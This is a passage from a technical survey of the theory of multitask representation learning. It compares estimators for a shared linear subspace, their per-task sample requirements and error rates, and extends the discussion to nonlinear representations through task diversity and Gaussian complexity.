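The extra factor of k seems to come from the method of proof rather than the problem itself. *The Geometry of Multitask Learning* (Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe, 2026) bounds the target's excess risk by a term of order k/n₂ plus the squared subspace error, defined as the squared sine of the largest angle between the learned and true subspaces. Because this angle measures the error in the worst direction, the bound doesn't require the target head to be random. For well-conditioned inputs and equally used features, the paper gives an estimator whose squared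 subspace error is of order kd/(n₁T), without the extra k or the logarithm. This estimator differs from the least-squares fit that Du and colleagues analyse, so the result doesn't prove that the least-squares fit does equally well.

### Finding the best fit

The theorem applies to the exact minimiser of the source error, which may be hard to find. The source stage multiplies two unknowns, B and the heads, so the error is not a convex function of them. A method that reduces the error step by step is therefore not guaranteed in general to reach the minimum. In slides on their paper, Du and colleagues listed provable algorithms as a direction for future work.

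*Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning* (Ding, Du and Fang, 2026) gives such an algorithm. The algorithm runs gradient descent on the source error from small random values, and halfway through it adds a penalty that keeps B and the matrix of heads on a similar scale. If the source tasks use all the features to a similar degree, the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem. Apart from logarithms, the target bounds match those above. They are kd/(n₁T) + k/n₂ for a spread-out random target head and k²d/(n₁T) + k/n₂ without that assumption.

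Ding and colleagues also present their source error, of order kd/(n₁T), as k times smaller than the one Du and colleagues had proved for the exact minimiser. This conflicts with Step 1, where the bound on E already has order kd/(n₁T), apart from the logarithm, whenever T is at most d. The advance by Ding and colleagues is an algorithm that provably finds a good solution. But it needs source inputs with nearly equal variance in every direction and, if they are Gaussian, about dk examples per task, which is 10,000 in the worked example before constants.

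### Why each source task needs more than d examples

The theorem requires n₁ ≫ d, so it doesn't show that a learner can make up for tiny source tasks by having many of them. With d = 1,000, a million source examples split into 100 tasks of 10,000 may satisfy the theorem's conditions, but the same million split into 100,000 tasks of ten cannot. *Understanding Few-Shot Multi-Task Representation Learning Theory*, an explainer from the Blog Track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, overlooks this requirement and presents the theorem as support for learning from many small tasks. That reading is plausible if one looks only at the main part of the source term, where n₁ and T appear only as the product n₁T.

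This restriction is awkward for a theory of few-shot learning, because a source task with many more than d examples doesn't need help from other tasks. In the worked example, least squares could learn each source task separately with an excess risk of about 0.11σ². The theorem therefore suits the case in which the source tasks have plenty of data and only the target has little. Many meta-learning methods train instead on thousands of small tasks built to resemble the target, with perhaps five labelled images per class, and the theorem gives no guarantee for these. Boursier, Konobeev and Flammarion (2022), in *Trace norm regularization for multi-task learning with scarce data*, consider the case with fewer than d examples per task to be the relevant one in most applications, since new tasks are often easier to obtain than more data on old ones.

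The restriction is milder when all the source tasks label the same images. Du and colleagues remark that their results extend to a single dataset with many classes, with n₁ replacing n₁T in the bound. Here n₁ is the total number of labelled images, so the dataset must have more than d images, but a single class may have far fewer. However, a thousand classes on the same images no longer count as a thousand times as much data.

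The proof uses this requirement when comparing sample variances with true ones. If a task has fewer than d examples, its sample inputs have zero variance in at least one direction, which is less than 0.9 times the true variance. The task's coefficients could then be wrong by any amount in that direction without changing the predictions on its examples. Boursier and colleagues note that restricted isometry, the standard condition in this area, fails for such small samples. It requires every low-rank error in the coefficients to change the predictions on the examples by an amount close to the error's true size, but an error confined to one task has rank one and can leave those predictions unchanged.

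But if the learned shared subspace leaves out a direction that many tasks use, predictions get worse on all of them, and a direction that can't be detected in one task's ten or fifty examples can usually be detected in another's. The proof requires each task's examples to reveal all d directions on their own, when it would be enough for the tasks to reveal them jointly. In *Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024) call the requirement of order d examples per task "counterintuitive" for a method meant to combine data across tasks. They reduce it to about k + kd/T examples per task, apart from logarithms and constants, which is 110 in the worked example.

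## How accurately the shared subspace can be estimated

When the features are linear, the source stage only has to find the k-dimensional subspace that contains every task's coefficient vector. Statisticians have several algorithms for this besides the least-squares fit that Du and colleagues analysed. Some work with two examples per task, so the requirement of more than d comes from particular methods, not the problem itself.

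### Subspace error and target risk

The subspace error, s, is the sine of the largest angle between the learned and true subspaces. Equivalently, it is the greatest distance from any unit vector in the true subspace to the learned subspace. It is 0 if the two subspaces coincide and 1 if some direction in the true subspace is orthogonal to the learned one.

To see why the square of s adds to the target risk, suppose the d entries of the target input x are independent Gaussians with variance 1.

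1. Split the target's coefficient vector θ₀ into a part inside the learned subspace and a leftover part outside it. The leftover has some length a, which is at most s‖θ₀‖. No head on the learned features can reproduce it, so the excess risk is at least a².
2. With isotropic Gaussian inputs, the leftover signal is independent of the learned features. In the target stage it acts as extra noise and raises the noise variance from σ² to σ² + a².
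3. By Mourtada's formula, fitting k weights with that much noise costs (σ² + a²)·k/(n₂ − k − 1).

The expected excess risk is therefore a² + (σ² + a²)·k/(n₂ − k − 1). If n₂ is at least 2k + 2, as Cai and colleagues assume, this is at most 2s²‖θ₀‖² + 2σ²k/n₂. For example, let k = 10, n₂ = 100 and σ² = 1, and let θ₀ have length 1. Fitting the head then adds 0.11 to the risk. A subspace error of 0.1 adds at most another 0.011, and an error of 0.5 adds at most another 0.28.

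When the inputs have unequal variances, the s² term also grows with the largest variance of the target inputs in any direction. For most targets, s overstates the loss because a random head depends only partly on the worst direction.

### The method of moments

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, gave an estimator that never fits an individual task:

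1. For every source example, whatever its task, compute the d-by-d matrix y²xxᵀ.
2. Average these matrices over all n₁T examples.
3. Take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is the learned subspace.

This works because labels tend to be large when x points along the task's coefficient vector θ. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and a unit vector u, the average of y²⟨u, x⟩² is ‖θ‖² + σ² if u is perpendicular to θ, and 3‖θ‖² + σ² if u points along θ. The 3 is the average fourth power of a standard Gaussian. Averaged over all tasks, the matrix is a multiple of the identity plus 2BSBᵀ, where S is the task covariance, so its top k eigenvectors span the shared subspace.

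The estimate depends only on an average over the examples pooled from all tasks. One example per task is therefore enough if there are at least about dk² examples in total, up to logarithmic factors, even though no method could learn any single task from one example.

The estimator depends heavily on the inputs being Gaussian. If each entry of x is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every θ_t lies along a coordinate axis, then y²xxᵀ averages to a multiple of the identity, whose eigenvectors carry no information about the tasks.

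If the source tasks use all features equally, the subspace error is of order √(dk²/(n₁T)). The error stays above zero even without label noise, because y²xxᵀ still varies from example to example.

### Alternating minimization

Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization*, returned to the source error itself. For arbitrary inputs, finding its minimum is NP-hard, so they too assume isotropic Gaussian inputs. Fitting B with the heads fixed is easy, however, and so is fitting the heads with B fixed, because each is an ordinary least-squares problem. Their algorithm switches between the two:

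1. Start from a rough estimate of B, such as the one from the method of moments.
2. Take a batch of new tasks. Keep B fixed and fit each task's k head weights on half of its examples.
3. Keep those heads fixed and fit all dk entries of B on the other halves.
4. Make the columns of B orthonormal, then repeat with another batch.

Using new tasks and separate halves keeps the data in each step independent of the estimates it uses, as the proof requires. If the initial estimate is good enough, each round at least halves the error until label noise prevents further improvement. If the tasks use all features equally, the root-mean-square sine of the k angles between the subspaces is then about σ√(dk/(n₁T)). The largest sine can be √k times as large, so the guaranteed bound on s is only of order σ√(dk²/(n₁T)).

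This error is proportional to σ, unlike the error of the method of moments. Thekumparampil and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation with 100-dimensional inputs, five features, and 200 tasks of 25 examples each, varying the standard deviation of the noise from 0.0001 to 100. As the noise decreased, the error of alternating minimization fell in proportion, while that of the method of moments did not fall. Alternating minimization still did better than the method of moments when it started from random values, so the good start may matter only for the proof.

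For heads of length 1, each task needs about k² + (1 + kσ²)·k·log T examples, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. With k = 10 and T = 100, that is about 150 examples per task when the noise is negligible and 600 when σ² = 1. The log T factor arises because a task's few examples can by chance barely vary along one of the k features, which makes its fitted head very inaccurate. With more tasks, this is more likely to happen to at least one of them. Thekumparampil and colleagues also give a version that skips such tasks and needs only about k² examples per task when the noise is small enough.

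### Averages over split samples

The estimator in *Learning with Shared Representations* (Niu, Su and colleagues, 2024) averages within each task before multiplying anything. For a single example of task t, the expected value of yx is Σ_tθ_t, which equals θ_t if the inputs are isotropic.

1. Split each task's examples into two halves and average yx over each half. This gives two vectors, z_t and z′_t.
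2. Add up the matrices n₁z_t(z′_t)ᵀ over all tasks.
3. Take the top k singular vectors of the sum.

The split makes the errors in z_t and z′_t independent, so their product averages to zero. Multiplying a single average by itself would add the square of its error, which depends on the covariance and fourth moments of the inputs and can hide the subspace. With the split, the method works for any inputs with light tails and reasonably balanced variances, and it needs only two examples per task.

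Averaging first also removes noise. If the tasks use all features equally, the subspace error is of order √(dk/(n₁T)) + √(dk²/(n₁²T)). The second term is larger when n₁ < k. The table applies this formula to a million source examples with d = 1,000 and k = 10.

| Source tasks T | Examples per task n₁ | √(dk/(n₁T)) | √(dk²/(n₁²T)) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
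| 100,000 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

Du and colleagues' theorem covers only the first row. Niu and colleagues recommend using a fixed budget for "elephant" tasks, which have plenty of data, rather than for many "squirrel" tasks, which have little. They also prove that no method can avoid the penalty for very small tasks. Their upper bound includes a factor of log³(d + n₁T), which is about 2,600 here, so the table shows how the error scales rather than the error the bound guarantees.

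Their method also allows tasks of different sizes by weighting each task by its number of examples. If the heads are random and evenly spread, the same rate holds as long as the largest task has at most √(T/k) times the average number of examples, up to a constant factor. For k = 10, √(T/k) is about 3 with 100 tasks and 32 with 10,000.

The method assumes that the vectors Σ_tθ_t share a k-dimensional subspace, whereas the prediction model assumes only that the vectors θ_t do. Suppose two tasks both have θ = (1, 0), but the two inputs are uncorrelated in one task and have correlation 0.5 in the other. One feature is enough to predict the labels in both tasks, yet Σ_tθ_t is (1, 0) in one and (1, 0.5) in the other, and these vectors span a plane. Cai and colleagues point out that projecting onto the span of the Σ_tθ_t may discard directions needed for a target task. The method is safe when the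 inputs are isotropic but harder to justify when the input covariances differ between tasks.

### Gradient descent

Engineers usually train B and the heads together by gradient descent. As a step towards justifying this, Tripuraneni and colleagues added to the source error a penalty that keeps B and the heads on a similar scale, and proved that every local minimum inside a bounded region is close to the true subspace. As Ding and colleagues note, the proof doesn't show that gradient descent ends up inside that region.

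The two-phase algorithm of Ding and colleagues has no such gap, and none of its steps requires a matrix decomposition. The first half brings B and W, the matrix whose columns are the heads, within a fixed distance of a correct solution. The second half adds the penalty ‖BᵀB − WWᵀ‖²/8, which stops errors in B and W from reinforcing each other, so the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

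The requirement of about dk examples per task comes from the first half, where the proof needs every task's sample variance to be within about 1/√k of 1 in every direction. The second half needs only a fixed tolerance, which takes about d examples per task. The required accuracy also rises quickly as the tasks use the features less evenly. If the largest eigenvalue of S, λ₁, is four times the smallest, λ_k, the sample variances must be accurate to about 1/64, which takes some 4,000d examples per task with Gaussian inputs, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm probably needs far fewer in practice.

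The table compares the four methods when the tasks use all features equally and σ² = 1. Its last column uses d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100 and n₁ = 10,000, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples per task | Inputs | Order of the bound on s | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of moments | 1 | Isotropic Gaussian | √(dk²/(n₁T)) | 0.32 |
| Alternating minimization | about k² log T | Isotropic Gaussian | √(dk²/(n₁T)) | 0.32 |
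| Split averages | 2 | Light tails; the Σ_tθ_t share a subspace | √(dk/(n₁T)) + √(dk²/(n₁²T)) | 0.10 |
| Two-phase gradient descent | about dk | Nearly equal variance in every direction | √(dk²/(n₁T)) | 0.32 |

A smaller subspace error extends the range of targets that benefit from source data. Learning a target alone gives an error of about d/n₂, so negative transfer becomes possible once s² is larger than that. In the example, s² is 0.1 for the method of moments, and learning alone has the better bound when the target has more than about 10,000 examples. For split averages, s² is 0.01 and the threshold rises to 100,000. In general, the threshold is n₁T/k² for the method of moments and, if n₁ is at least k, n₁T/k for split averages.

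### The optimal rate for linear tasks

Tripuraneni and colleagues proved the first lower bound on the error of any method. On some sets of tasks, the error is at least of order √(dk/(n₁T)), the rate one would guess from dividing the dk entries of B by the number of examples. Niu and colleagues proved a stronger lower bound that depends on λ_k, the strength of the feature combination that the source tasks use least. The error bound for their estimator matches this lower bound when λ₁ and λ_k are similar. Otherwise, the main term of the estimator's bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(λ₁/λ_k).

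In November 2026, Cai and colleagues removed that factor. With σ² = 1, the best achievable subspace error is of order

**√(d/(λ_k n₁T)) + √(d/(λ_k² n₁²T))**,

or 1 if the sum is greater than 1. The largest eigenvalue does not appear.

A simplified version of the problem shows where both terms come from. Suppose each task provides an estimate of θ_t whose error e_t is independent of everything else and has variance 1/n₁ in every direction. Average the products of each estimate with itself over the T tasks. The result has three parts:

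- **Signal.** The products θ_tθ_tᵀ average to BSBᵀ, whose eigenvalue along the weakest direction is λ_k.
- **Signal times noise.** The products of θ_t with e_t average to zero over many tasks. With T tasks, what remains along the weakest direction has size about √(λ_k/n₁)·√(d/T).
- **Noise times noise.** The products e_te_tᵀ average to 1/n₁ times the identity, which doesn't change any eigenvector. The random variation around this average has size about (1/n₁)·√(d/T).

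A disturbance tilts an eigenvector by roughly the size of the disturbance divided by the eigenvalue gap, which here is λ_k. Dividing the two random parts by λ_k gives the two terms of the rate. The earlier bounds effectively used the size of the signal-times-noise part along the strongest direction, √(λ₁/n₁)·√(d/T). That part is larger there, but the strongest direction also has a larger eigenvalue and so tilts less.

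The ratio of the noise-times-noise term to the signal-times-noise term is 1/√(n₁λ_k), so the error's dependence on λ_k changes at n₁λ_k ≈ 1. Above that point, where the average squared signal in the weakest direction exceeds the noise in a single task's estimate, s falls as 1/√λ_k, and below it s falls as 1/λ_k. Cai and colleagues simulated 50,000 tasks with 1,000 examples each and five-dimensional inputs, and varied n₁λ_k from 0.01 to 100. On logarithmic axes, the fitted slopes were −0.91 below the transition point and −0.54 above it, close to the predicted −1 and −½.

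The upper bound requires every source task's sample variance in every direction to lie between two fixed positive constants, so n₁ must be at least d. It also assumes independent, light-tailed noise with the same variance in every task. For the lower bound to match it, n₁ must exceed a constant times d, both d and T must exceed k by a constant factor, k must be at least a constant times log T, and T must not be exponentially large in n₁.

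This result again requires on the order of d examples per task. With that many examples, the noise-times-noise term matters only when some feature is rare. If the tasks use all k features equally, λ_k is about 1/k, so n₁λ_k is at least d/k, which is well above 1.

### Why least-squares estimates need whitening

In real regression problems, the errors e_t have more variance in some directions than in others, because least squares estimates a coefficient poorly along directions in which the task's inputs vary little. The covariance of e_t is σ²/n₁ times the inverse of the sample covariance of the task's inputs. The noise-times-noise part therefore no longer averages to a multiple of the identity, and it can rotate the eigenvectors no matter how many tasks there are.

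Cai and colleagues give a two-dimensional example. Every task has θ = (σ/√n₁, 0), and every inverse sample covariance has ones on the diagonal and a number c between 0 and 1 off the diagonal. As T grows, the average outer product of each task's estimate with itself approaches σ²/n₁ times a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and c off the diagonal. The angle between that matrix's top eigenvector and the true direction is ½·arctan(2c). For c = 0.5 the angle is 22.5 degrees, so the subspace error is 0.38 even with infinitely many tasks.

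Their remedy is to whiten the estimates, which means rescaling them so that the average error has equal variance in every direction:

1. Estimate each θ_t by ordinary least squares.
2. Average the inverse sample covariances over the tasks, and call the result A.
3. Multiply every estimate by A^(−1/2). The average error covariance is now exactly σ²/n₁ times the identity.
4. Find the k-dimensional subspace that best fits the rescaled estimates, using the top singular vectors of the matrix that has these estimates as its rows.
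5. Multiply that subspace by A^(1/2) to undo the rescaling.

Cai and colleagues tested this in 20 dimensions with 40 examples per task and correlated inputs. As the number of tasks rose from 200 to 204,800, the error without whitening levelled off at about 0.20, while the error with whitening fell to 0.0054.

Whitening removes a bias that is at most of order 1/(n₁λ_k). With 10,000 examples per task and ten equally used features, this bound is about 0.001, which is negligible next to a subspace error of 0.1. Whitening is worthwhile when a feature is weak, or when there are so many tasks that the random error is smaller than the bias.

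### A feature that only one task uses

The difference between the old and new rates is easiest to see when one feature is rare. In an example from Cai and colleagues, the shared subspace has two directions. Of the T tasks, one has its coefficient vector along direction 2 and the rest have theirs along direction 1, so the eigenvalues of the task covariance are λ₁ = 1 − 1/T and λ₂ = 1/T.

Let d = 100, n₁ = 10,000 and T = 100, so that λ₁ = 0.99 and λ₂ = 0.01. Before constants, the two bounds are

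- **earlier bound:** √(λ₁d/(λ₂²n₁T)) + √(d/(λ₂²n₁²T)) = 0.995 + 0.01, or about 1;
- **new bound:** √(d/(λ₂n₁T)) + √(d/(λ₂²n₁²T)) = 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11.

A subspace error cannot exceed 1, so the earlier bound gives no information. The new bound guarantees that the learner finds the rare direction quite accurately. For a target that relies entirely on direction 2, the subspace error adds about 0.11², or 0.012, to the risk.

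The 0.1 equals √(d/n₁), the error from estimating the single task's coefficient vector from its own data alone. The other 99 tasks contain no information about direction 2, but according to the new bound they hardly make it harder to find. Under the earlier bound, they appeared to make it impossible to find.

Adding more tasks that use only direction 1 eventually makes the estimate worse. The 0.1 term stays the same, but the noise-times-noise term becomes √(dT)/n₁, which is 0.03 for 1,000 tasks, 0.1 for 10,000 and 0.32 for 100,000. It exceeds the 0.1 term when T exceeds n₁. To learn the rare feature, it is therefore better to find more tasks that use it, since more tasks of the common kind at best don't help. In simulations with d = 20, n₁ = 400 and between 50 and 1,600 tasks, the measured error followed the new rate more closely than the old one, which grew too quickly.

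### Classification and nonlinear regression

Cai and colleagues prove the same rate for binary classification. The label is 1 with probability g(⟨θ_t, x⟩), where g is a fixed curve such as the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The inputs must be isotropic Gaussian, but the estimator is simpler than the one for linear regression. It averages yx within each task and takes the top k singular vectors of the matrix of averages, without fitting a model to any task or knowing g.

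This works because the Gaussian's symmetry makes the expected value of yx a multiple of θ_t, whatever the shape of g, and makes the errors inside the shared subspace uncorrelated with those outside it. Splitting and whitening are therefore unnecessary. For the logistic curve, the upper bound holds with as few as two examples per task. The matching lower bound requires n₁ to exceed a constant times k, k to be at most d/2, and T to be at most about d times an exponential in n₁.

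A simulation with 4,000 logistic tasks of 200 examples each showed the same dependence on the rare feature. Raising the share of tasks that used the common direction reduced the error at first but then made little difference. Raising the share that used the rare direction from 1% to 3% reduced the error substantially.

For regression with labels y = g(⟨θ_t, x⟩) + noise, the upper and lower bounds agree only up to logarithmic factors. With L = log(e·n₁T/λ_k), the upper bound multiplies the signal-times-noise term by √L and the noise-times-noise term by L. In the rare-direction example, L is about 19, which would raise 0.11 to 0.63. The theorem allows g to be linear, so it extends the sharper dependence on λ_k, up to logarithmic factors, to linear regression with few examples per task, provided that the inputs are isotropic Gaussian.

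Both results require g to have a nonzero average slope. If g is the cosine, for example, yx averages to zero for every θ_t, so the estimator has no signal. The features are also still linear combinations of the inputs, so these models are nonlinear only in the step from features to label.

### What these results still assume

The results above all assume that k is known. In practice the learner has to choose k by separating weak features from noise, which gets harder as features get rarer. In the rare-direction example with 100 tasks, the average squared estimate is about 0.0101 along direction 2 and 0.0001 along each unused direction, so the feature is easy to detect. With 100,000 tasks, these averages are 0.00011 and 0.00010, and chance can raise the largest average among the unused directions to about 0.000106. A learner that chose k = 1 as a result would miss direction 2 entirely.

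The optimal rate also assumes that all tasks have the same number of examples. Niu and colleagues allow unequal numbers, but with the extra factor of √(λ₁/λ_k). For unequal tasks, Cai and colleagues expect the right measure to be a task covariance that gives more informative tasks more weight, with the estimates weighted to match.

Popular source data also violate the assumption that tasks are independent. ImageNet labels each photograph with one category, so a positive example for one task is a negative example for all the others. This dependence could reduce the effective number of tasks or change the rate.

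Finally, all the coefficient vectors have to lie exactly in the shared subspace. If they only lie near it, more source data cannot remove all of the error, and the remaining error may do the most damage along the weakly used directions, where the signal is already hard to find.

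## Bounds for nonlinear representations and the general definition of task diversity

When φ is a neural network, the learner chooses it from a class H of candidates instead of estimating a shared subspace. An error bound therefore needs a way to measure how much data this choice takes without counting the entries of a d-by-k matrix. If the heads are nonlinear too, the bound also needs a replacement for λ_k as the measure of how well the source tasks cover the target.

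### Measuring a class of functions by how well it fits noise

Gaussian complexity, a version of the Gaussian averages that Maurer and colleagues used, measures the size of a class by how closely its members can match pure noise. For a class of functions on N inputs, the calculation is as follows:

1. Draw an independent standard Gaussian number g_i for each input x_i.
2. Find the function q in the class that makes (1/N)·Σ g_i q(x_i) as large as possible.
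3. Average that largest value over many draws of the noise.

If q has several outputs, each output gets its own noise and the matches add up.

A class with only one function has complexity zero, because its match with the noise averages zero. A class that contains a function for every assignment of +1 and −1 to the inputs has complexity of about 0.8, however large N is. Linear heads of length at most 1, acting on k uncorrelated features of variance 1, have complexity of about √(k/N). For k = 10, that is 0.32 with 100 inputs and 0.03 with 10,000. Most classes with a fixed number of parameters similarly have complexity √(C/N), where C reflects the size of the class.

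### Nonlinear features with linear heads

Du and colleagues use a closely related measure, the Gaussian width of a set of vectors. To compute it, take the largest inner product between a random Gaussian vector and any member of the set, then average over the random vectors. The unit vectors in an m-dimensional space have a width of about √m, so the squared width works as a count of dimensions.

The linear proof's starting point, ‖D‖² ≤ 2⟨ε, D⟩, still holds, where D lists the errors in the fitted source predictions and ε the label noise. Dividing by ‖D‖ shows that the length of D is at most twice the inner product of ε with a unit vector. Within each task, that unit vector is a combination of the fitted features and the true features. Let G be the Gaussian width of the set of all such unit vectors, for any two representations in H. The total squared source error is then at most of order σ²G²,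 apart from a term for δ, and the theorem is

**expected excess risk ≤ C·σ²·[ (G² + log(1/δ))/(n₁T) + (k + log(1/δ))/n₂ ]**.

The source and target heads must meet the same conditions as in the linear theorem, but the inputs for all tasks must now come from one distribution. G² replaces kd·log(κn₁). It also accounts for the source heads, because even if H contained only the true φ, the T heads could still vary along kT dimensions.

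Two further conditions set the sample sizes. In each source task, the variances and covariances of the features computed from the n₁ examples must match their true values to within 10%, for every pair of representations in H at once. The n₂ target examples must meet the same requirement, but only for one pair fixed in advance. For linear features, this takes about d examples per source task and about k target examples.

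For a large network, the first condition can be impossible to meet. If H contains a network whose features are zero on all n₁ sample inputs but not elsewhere, its sample variance is zero even though its true variance is positive. The source term can also be too large. If networks in H can produce any features at all on the sample inputs, the squared width G² is about n₁T, so the source term stays near σ² however much data the learner has. The theorem therefore applies to networks too small to memorise their training data. For larger two-layer networks, Du and colleagues limit the size of the weights instead of the number of features.

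### Two distances between representations

Tripuraneni and colleagues' general theory of transfer allows any class F of heads whose outputs don't change too steeply with the features, and any bounded loss that doesn't change too steeply with the prediction.

The learner never observes φ itself, only labels that depend on φ through the source heads. Tripuraneni and colleagues therefore judge a candidate φ′ by the harm it does to prediction. Suppose a task has true head f, but the learner has to use φ′ and can choose the best head for it. The cost of φ′ for that task is

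cost(f; φ′) = the minimum over f′ in F of the expected value of ℓ(f′(φ′(x)), y) − ℓ(f(φ(x)), y),

where ℓ is the loss. This gives two distances between φ′ and the true φ:

- **The task-averaged distance** is the average of cost(f_t; φ′) over the T source tasks.
- **The worst-case distance** is the largest cost(f₀; φ′) over all heads f₀ in a class F₀, which contains every target head the guarantee should cover.

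The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse over F₀ if, for every φ′ in H,

**worst-case distance ≤ (task-averaged distance)/ν + ε**.

If ν is close to 1, a representation that works on the source tasks also works on every target in F₀. If ν is 0.01, a representation's excess risk on a target task can be 100 times its average excess risk on the source tasks. The constant ε allows for targets that the source tasks cover only approximately.

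With squared error and linear heads, this definition reduces to quantities from the linear proof. Using φ′ instead of φ adds error wᵀMw on a task with head w, where M describes the signal that φ′ misses. The task-averaged distance is the trace of MS, and the worst-case distance over heads of length at most 1 is the largest eigenvalue of M. The trace of MS is at least λ_k times that eigenvalue, so the source tasks are (λ_k, 0)-diverse. The same algebra works when φ is a neural network. In the ripe-fruit example, leaving out colour gives a task-averaged distance of 0.01 and a worst-case distance of 1, so ν is 0.01.

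When the source heads have length 1, λ_k is at most 1/k. With the guarantee ν = λ_k, the bound therefore multiplies the source error by a factor of 1/λ_k, or at least k, as in the linear bound for a fixed target head.

### Separating the cost of features from the cost of heads

The error bound combines three steps. The source stage makes the task-averaged distance of φ̂ small, diversity turns this into a small worst-case distance, and the target stage adds the cost of fitting a head to n₂ examples. Apart from constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the result is

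**excess risk ≤ (1/ν)·√((C(H) + T·C(F))/(n₁T)) + √(C(F)/n₂) + ε**.

C(H) and C(F) are the sizes of the representation and head classes. Learning the target task alone gives a bound of order √((C(H) + C(F))/n₂), so transfer removes C(H) from the part that depends on the scarce target data. The source heads contribute T·C(F)/(n₁T), or C(F)/n₁, because each is learned only from its own task's examples. With T fixed, the source term shrinks as n₁ grows, whereas the 1/√T term in the bound of Maurer and colleagues does not.

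The difficult step is the first one. It requires the Gaussian complexity of a combined class, in which the learner chooses φ and T heads together and the heads act on features that are themselves uncertain. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a chain rule that splits this complexity in two:

G(combined) ≤ 128·log(n₁T)·[L_F·G(H) + G(F)] + a negligible term.

Here G is Gaussian complexity, and L_F is the maximum rate at which a head's output can change with its features. G(H) is computed on all n₁T inputs. G(F) is computed on the n₁ inputs of one task, using the features from H that make G(F) largest.

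The proof counts noticeably different functions, as Baxter's did. Suppose a list of N_H representations includes one within distance a of every φ in H. Suppose also that, for each listed representation, each task has a list of N_F heads that includes one within distance b of every possible head. Replacing φ and the heads with their nearest listed neighbours changes the predictions by at most L_F·a + b. The lists give N_H·N_F^T combinations, and the logarithm of this number is log N_H + T·log N_F, so the contributions of the representation and the heads add instead of multiplying. Standard inequalities then convert the counts back into Gaussian complexities, which introduces the factor log(n₁T).

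Maurer and colleagues had used a chain rule with better logarithmic factors, but one of its terms is not a Gaussian complexity and is hard to bound for many classes. The newer rule directly combines a complexity bound for a type of network with one for a type of head. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (2025) extends the same approach to diffusion models, which generate data such as images by gradually removing noise. Under a similar diversity condition, transfer again removes the contribution of choosing φ from the part of the error that depends on the target data.

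### Logistic regression, deep networks and index models

Tripuraneni and colleagues work out the bound for three models.

| Model | Representation | Heads | Loss | Guaranteed ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | k linear features | Linear | Logistic | of order λ_k |
| Deep network | tanh network with k outputs | Linear | Squared | of order λ_k |
| Index model | One linear feature | Any monotonic curve of slope at most 1 | Absolute | at least 1/T |

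**Logistic regression.** The label is 1 with a probability that depends on ⟨w_t, Bᵀx⟩ through the logistic function. The excess logistic loss is never more than one eighth of the squared difference between the fitted and true values of ⟨w_t, Bᵀx⟩. Unless those values are large, it is also not much less, so ν is again of order λ_k. The bound is of order

(1/λ_k)·[√(dk²/(n₁T)) + √(k/n₁)] + √(k/n₂).

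The theorem requires n₁ to be at least of order d + log T, so it too excludes small source tasks. It also limits the length of the inputs to order √(kn₂). Inputs that vary in all d directions have length about √d, so n₂ must be at least of order d/k. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, that is about 100 target examples, ignoring constants, or ten times the number of weights in the head.

In the earlier worked example (T = 100, n₁ = 10,000, n₂ = 100, all features equally used), the bound is 10 × (0.32 + 0.03) + 0.32, or 3.8. The bound for learning the target alone is √(d/n₂), or 3.2. Neither bound is informative, because assigning probability ½ to every example gives a logistic loss of only 0.69. With a hundred times as many examples per source task, the transfer bound falls to 0.66. The linear theorem of Du and colleagues gives useful values with far less data because its error falls as 1/(n₁T), without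 the square root, and is proportional to the noise variance. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bounds of Tripuraneni and colleagues depend instead on the size of the inputs, so they don't approach zero when the labels are nearly noiseless.

**Deep networks.** Here φ is a network with J layers. For each layer j, M_j limits the sum of the absolute weights going into any one unit. Every network in H must also produce k features that are not close to being linear combinations of one another. If the inputs have length at most D, the source term for learning φ is of order

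k·M_J⁶·D·√J·(M₁M₂⋯M_{J−1}) / (λ_k·√(n₁T)).

The product of the M_j grows exponentially with depth. If each unit takes 768 inputs with weights of size 1/√768, a typical scale at the start of training, each M_j is about 28. In a ten-layer network, the product over the first nine layers is then about 10¹³, and offsetting it requires about 10²⁶ source examples. The bound for learning the target alone contains a similar product divided by √n₂. The analysis therefore supports transfer only by comparing two upper bounds, both of which are far too large to describe a real network's error.

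In an index model, all tasks depend on one shared score ⟨b, x⟩, and each task applies its own monotonic curve to it. The guarantee covers targets whose curve is within ε of a weighted average of the source curves. The added error from using a wrong b is a convex function of the curve, so among these weighted averages it is largest at one of the source curves. Therefore ν is at least the average added error over the T source tasks divided by the largest. This ratio is 1 if a wrong b harms all the source tasks equally, and it falls to its minimum of 1/T if a wrong b harms only one.

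In that worst case, the source term grows in proportion to √T for learning b and to T for learning the curves, where T is the number of tasks. Tripuraneni and colleagues reply that the set of possible targets also grows with T, so the problem becomes harder too. But for someone with one fixed target, the guarantee gets worse with every added task on which a wrong b would not increase the error.

### Source heads that are too flexible

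Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, studied the case where source and target tasks use different classes of heads. In their simplest example, the source heads are linear, but the target task is to output the k features themselves. The target head is therefore known in advance, so nothing has to be fitted in the target stage.

Even unlimited noiseless source data cannot distinguish the features Bᵀx from the rotated features QBᵀx. This ambiguity did not matter when the target stage fitted its own head, but here no head can undo the rotation. If Q reverses every sign, each predicted feature is wrong by twice its true value.

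In general, transfer without a permanent error requires every representation that is optimal for the source tasks to be optimal for the target. If even one is not, no ν above zero satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Xu and Tewari call this negative transfer, though whether the source data increase the target error depends on n₂. The error from a wrong Q doesn't shrink with more target examples, so with enough of them, learning from the target data alone does better. In this example, letting the target stage fit a k-by-k matrix on top of the features removes this error and adds only k² coefficients.

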